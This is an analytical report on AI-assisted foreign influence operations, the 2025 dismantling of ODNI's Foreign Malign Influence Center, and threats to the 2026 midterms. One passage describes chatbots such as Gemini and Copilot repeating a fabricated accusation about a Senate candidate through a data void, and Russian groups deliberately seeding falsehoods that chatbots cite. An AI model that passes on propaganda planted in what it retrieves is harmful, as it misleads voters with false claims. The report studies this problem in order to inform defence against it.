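Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational" in their essay on the documents. There is strong evidence that GoLaxy collects data, but little that its propaganda works. Much of the evidence for the propaganda is the company's own description of its products, and The New York Times could not establish from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used the system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. An earlier effort to use fake Facebook accounts to build support for China's Covid lockdowns seems to have made little difference. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any election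 work, but it began removing references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they don't show that China's abilities jumped after the agencies' judgement of September 2024. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that monitors and manages public opinion, mostly within China, and warns against exaggerating or underestimating the industry's impact.

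### The judgement two years on

The agencies' judgement covered only what they had seen by September 2024. Its main point, that AI speeds up influence operations without transforming them, still fits most of the public evidence. The officials also said that foreign actors were behind in all three areas, a claim that has held up much less well.

Restrictions on commercial AI tools have not stopped propagandists from using them. OpenAI found that by June 2025 Chinese operators were using ChatGPT to write posts and comments, as well as performance reviews describing that work for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

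Later reports describe more ambitious uses of AI. In October 2026, OpenAI said that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank, which hired unwitting employees for a campaign against Ukraine's reputation in Latin America (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). Iranian actors used AI tools to polish articles and pitches, and a dozen online news outlets published the results. Anthropic reported that Russian and Iranian actors had tried to use its chatbot, Claude, to build networks of fake profiles and news sites.

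Most of this is faster writing, translation and planning, which is what "accelerant" meant. But the companies can report only the operations they catch, so their reports probably understate the problem. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told Drozdiak that his real concern was AI agents, which can now carry out a whole campaign from reconnaissance to distribution. If foreign governments come to rely on agents this way, "accelerant" will understate AI's role.

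China no longer has much trouble getting access to a capable model. GoLaxy's public platform has begun using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, according to The New York Times, so a firm like GoLaxy does not need an account that an American company might close.

AI content has also become common in American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million before the 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the figures, which the project considers almost certainly too low. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. The use of AI in a video is therefore even weaker evidence than before that a foreign government made it, which strengthens Brandt's case for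 putting attribution first.

The third ability, spreading content, has changed in a way not anticipated in the 2024 update. A video that appeared on 20 October 2026 falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Brandt described the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published the day before the midterms. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, and Brandt called it almost exactly the play the group had used against Walz, though this time the video was probably AI-generated.

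The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Brandt attributed this to a data void. When a claim is new, reliable sources have not yet written about it, so a chatbot that searches for an answer may find little except the propaganda. The user then gets the claim from a familiar product instead of a stranger's post. The 2024 update had warned that AI content could spread through prominent figures, fake accounts and news sites, and staged leaks, but it had not warned about chatbots.

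Brandt thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had meant to reach the chatbots or had merely benefited from them. Other Russian actors have targeted chatbots deliberately, according to research by CASM Technology that the British think tank Demos published in July 2026. In nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate, Drozdiak reported. It's still unclear how many voters believed these falsehoods.

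## The 2025 dismantling and the dispute over it

Brandt left the center before the August 2025 cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations announced her as a senior fellow for technology and national security on 20 May 2025, in *CFR Welcomes Jessica Brandt and Michael Werz as Senior Fellows* (2025). The announcement gives neither the date she left government nor the reason. ODNI does not appear to have announced a successor, and the official documents and news reports about the cuts discuss the center without naming a director, so it is unclear who ran it in its last months as a separate office.

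### From a Senate bill to ODNI 2.0

Congress was the first to consider closing the center. On 15 July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 15 to 2 for S. 2342, its annual intelligence bill. Section 410 would have given the DNI 90 days from enactment to submit a plan for terminating the center, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The winding-down could not have begun until a year after enactment or 90 days after the plan was submitted, whichever was later.

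The provision probably came from an ODNI reform amendment by Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, which senators adopted by voice vote in a batch of more than 30. Most of the committee's Democrats, including Warner, then voted for the whole bill. Ron Wyden, one of the two who voted against it, criticized several of the changes to ODNI but did not mention the center. The committee held no recorded vote on the center itself, so the 15 to 2 vote for the bill is poor evidence of bipartisan support for closing it, although the committee's record lists no amendment to save it either.

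On 20 August, without waiting for the bill, Trump's DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced ODNI 2.0, a reorganization that ODNI (2025) said would shrink the office by over 40% by the end of the fiscal year and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* put the reduction at nearly 50%. The headcounts in Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* amount to a smaller cut of roughly a third, from nearly 2,000 people in February to about 1,300 after the reorganization.

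An official told Axios that the center would lose 19 staffers. ODNI expected the change to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the total savings, so cutting costs was at most a minor reason for singling the center out.

### What happened to the center, and what the law allowed

ODNI wrote that it was "refocusing" the center's functions and moving the core ones into the National Intelligence Council and Mission Integration, its directorate for coordinating the agencies' work. Axios reported that ODNI would "consolidate" the center within the council. Critics of the decision wrote in Just Security's *What Just Happened?* that Gabbard had "dismantled" the center and that other units would absorb what was left. Nextgov reported in 2026 that many of its responsibilities had gone to the council and to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which works against foreign spying.

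These mostly describe the same event. The choice of verb is partly political, but ODNI also had a legal reason to choose a mild one. Congress had established the Foreign Malign Influence Center by statute, and Gabbard had no power to terminate it in 2025. ODNI used a stronger verb for two other groups in the same fact sheet, announcing that it was "eliminating" the External Research Council and the Strategic Futures Group.

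The statute, as published by govinfo, lets the DNI terminate the center only after 31 December 2028. According to PolicyRisk, the DNI must first notify the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees of both chambers. The notice must include detailed plans showing that other offices can take over, and a timeline for winding down. The center therefore continues after that date until a DNI meets these conditions. Just Security traces the restriction to the 2019 law, but the amendment history on CustomsMobile shows that Congress added it in December 2022.

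Congress had anticipated the argument that other offices could do the center's work. It required the DNI to show all four panels, no earlier than 2029, that those offices could do it.

Congress did not change these terms in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became Public Law 119-60 in December 2025. The act ordered the DNI to terminate the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, another target of ODNI 2.0, but it has no section closing the Foreign Malign Influence Center. PolicyRisk's later edition of the code, which runs through Public Law 119-73, still has the 2028 clause.

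The Senate Intelligence Committee's next bill would also leave the center alone, while repealing five offices and programs that section 410 had listed, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

The center therefore still existed on paper after its dismantling. It is less clear whether Gabbard complied with the law, which requires a center with a director, analysts from every part of the intelligence community and an annual report, but sets no minimum size.

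### Did other units already do the work?

ODNI's first argument was that the Foreign Malign Influence Center was redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council and the counterintelligence center "already monitor" foreign efforts to influence Americans. This argument has more merit than critics acknowledged. The council wrote the October 2024 memorandum on post-election threats, and the Election Threats Executive and the notification framework are older than the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The Congressional Research Service had also noted that if the center closed, the intelligence community would remain responsible for its functions.

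But Congress created the center to coordinate, which involves more than monitoring. Both offices ODNI named existed in 2016, when the government struggled to assemble the evidence and decide what to tell voters. ODNI's plans for the counterintelligence center are also hard to reconcile with the argument. The fact sheet lists that center's future priorities as security clearance reform, deterring counterintelligence threats and investigating leaks, with no mention of foreign influence.

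Other parts of the government were also doing less of this work. Tucker and Madhani (2025) reported in *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office* that Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February 2025 and that the administration had made sweeping cuts at CISA. Just Security called the center the last federal body dedicated to the problem of foreign influence and asked Congress to make the administration say which agency would now coordinate the analysis.

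### Did the center serve to justify censorship?

ODNI also argued that the previous administration had used the center and its "predecessor entities" to justify suppressing free speech and censoring political opponents. It said it had found evidence of a multi-year relationship with social media companies that "may have been used to weaponize intelligence against Americans". The fact sheet includes none of that evidence, and "may have" is much weaker than the accusation of censorship.

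The main dispute is whether officials used their contacts with technology companies to get Americans' posts taken down. Nobody disputes that the contacts took place, and the Council on Foreign Relations credits Brandt with having "revitalized engagement with the technology sector".

Just Security replied that the center never recommended censoring particular sources or told citizens what to believe. It also pointed out that the center had publicized Iran's efforts against Trump. This account fits the center's public warnings, but the warnings are little evidence of what officials said to companies in private. A company might remove a post after a hint from an intelligence official, without any formal recommendation. Ruling that out would require records of the private conversations.

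Cotton and four Republican colleagues made the most careful version of the free-speech argument in their additional views on the 2027 bill. They said intelligence agencies should only do work that has a foreign link. One of their examples was the Department of Homeland Security's short-lived Disinformation Governance Board, which they called an attempt to restrict speech by labeling it disinformation. Their other examples involved that department's intelligence office and the National Counterterrorism Center.

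They did not mention the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Brandt's rule that the work "starts and ends" with attribution follows the same principle, and their argument is compatible with keeping the center if it followed that rule.

ODNI also cited the closure of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, and credited it to Trump and Rubio, by then Secretary of State, "in conjunction with Congress". But the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024) says the center's legal authority ended on 23 December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, after Congress declined to extend it. Some members of Congress had criticized the center's ties to organizations accused of restricting speech online. Just Security says the Trump administration shut down a related State Department unit in 2025,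 so ODNI may have merged the two events.

### Did officials coordinate with Twitter over the laptop story?

The fact sheet's only specific example concerns October 2020, when the New York Post published a story based on material from a laptop linked to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. ODNI alleged that the center, "then the Election Threats Executive", had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story shortly before Twitter removed it.

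The center did not open until 2022, and Brandt arrived in late 2023. To account for this, ODNI treated the Election Threats Executive as an earlier form of the center, which is partly fair because the post moved there in 2022. But Trump was president in October 2020, and his DNI, John Ratcliffe, oversaw the executive, so the events of that month can't show that the Biden administration misused the office.

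The claim could still be true of the executive, depending largely on what "coordinated" means. Telling Twitter that the agencies had no intelligence linking the story to Russia would be very different from asking Twitter to remove it. Emails or meeting notes might settle the matter, but ODNI attached none to the fact sheet.

### The 2026 midterms as a test

Early signs cast doubt on the argument that the center was redundant, which implied that the agencies could handle foreign threats to the next election about as well without it. Nextgov reported that, for the first time in nearly a decade, the intelligence community's annual threat assessment did not describe foreign threats to US elections. For months it was also unclear whether anyone was serving as Election Threats Executive.

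In May 2026, The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi, deputy director of the counterintelligence center, would share the coordinating role. According to the article, they told congressional aides that ODNI would keep the existing notification framework. An ODNI spokesperson said the office's briefings were "on par" with those of earlier election years.

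Democrats disagreed. Sen. Mark Warner and two other senators wrote in a letter of 9 June, published by Warner's office (2026), that ODNI's election security efforts were "clearly still in their infancy". Mastro and Cangialosi had briefed some Senate staff on 8 May, but the FBI and CISA had not met requests for briefings. The senators had received no intelligence products on election threats, despite what they described as several legal requirements. The senators were hardly neutral, and even in 2024 ODNI did not issue its first public update until July. But their complaints about missing briefings and reports were specific, and the agencies could easily have rebutted them if they were false.

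In comments to The Record, Warner also questioned how a warning would reach local election officials even if the intelligence agencies found something, since CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. The administration had also stopped funding a center that helped those officials share information about threats. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by October, sources were describing weaker federal cooperation with states and industry.

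Gabbard's own conduct made trust harder. In January she attended an FBI search of an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, part of the administration's re-examination of the 2020 election. In *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard’s Presence in Fulton County* (2026), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, Warner and Himes then accused her of having "puzzlingly sought to dismantle" the units that dealt with foreign election threats. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, defended her, telling The Record that she should know what was happening because foreign adversaries were getting more aggressive.

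ODNI then had three heads in one summer. Bill Pulte was acting DNI by 22 June (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Warn Acting DNI Pulte Against Illegal or Reckless Actions*, 2026). Jay Clayton succeeded him after a July confirmation hearing, where Warner asked Clayton to promise not to interfere in elections or comment on them inappropriately (*Congress grills National Intelligence nominee on potential election interference*).

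Warner and Himes said access improved under Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). In October the intelligence community sent Congress a classified assessment of foreign threats to the midterms, which the two Democrats described to reporters on 21 October (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They said Russia was trying to hurt the Democratic Party and undermine confidence in the vote, China was making more targeted efforts, and Iran and North Korea were also active. Himes said nothing suggested that any country had the capability or intent to interfere with the voting itself.

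The agencies could still produce an assessment without a separate center, which is decent evidence for part of ODNI's argument that the center was redundant. Just Security's 2025 judgement that the government had "effectively ended any meaningful" role was too strong.

The larger loss seems to have been in public disclosure. In 2024 ODNI published its own conclusions, including some that were awkward for each party. In October 2026 two Democrats told voters that a classified assessment had found Russia was working against Democrats. Their summary may have been accurate, but a Republican voter had little reason to trust it and no text to check it against.

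Outside researchers did much of the public work on individual operations. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, reported that these researchers had found Kremlin-backed groups reviving tactics from earlier elections. When Brandt wrote about the fake Talarico video, she also cited an attribution by independent researchers. In 2024, by contrast, federal agencies attributed the Bucks County video within about a day.

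Brandt discussed the midterms that October on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. The host, James Lindsay, gave his own takeaways in the council's *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). He kept the center's distinction between influence and interference, and counted bomb threats to polling places as interference. He also wrote that the second Trump administration had rolled back many of the protections the previous three administrations had built.

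Lindsay noted that Trump had warned in a televised July address that US election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack, and had alleged that China sought to influence the 2020 election. Trump gave no evidence of disrupted voting, and the Chinese actions he cited were legal purchases of voter rolls.

Warner and Himes feared that Trump would make a similar claim on Election Day. They asked Clayton and Ratcliffe, now the CIA director, to be available if that happened. Himes told reporters that he could then at least go on television and say that Congress had received no such intelligence.

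An official public account of the 2026 election may take a long time, if it comes at all. The intelligence community's declassified assessment of the 2022 midterms is dated December 2023, more than a year after the vote. Gabbard had chosen not to release a declassified assessment of the 2024 election, according to a September letter from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025).
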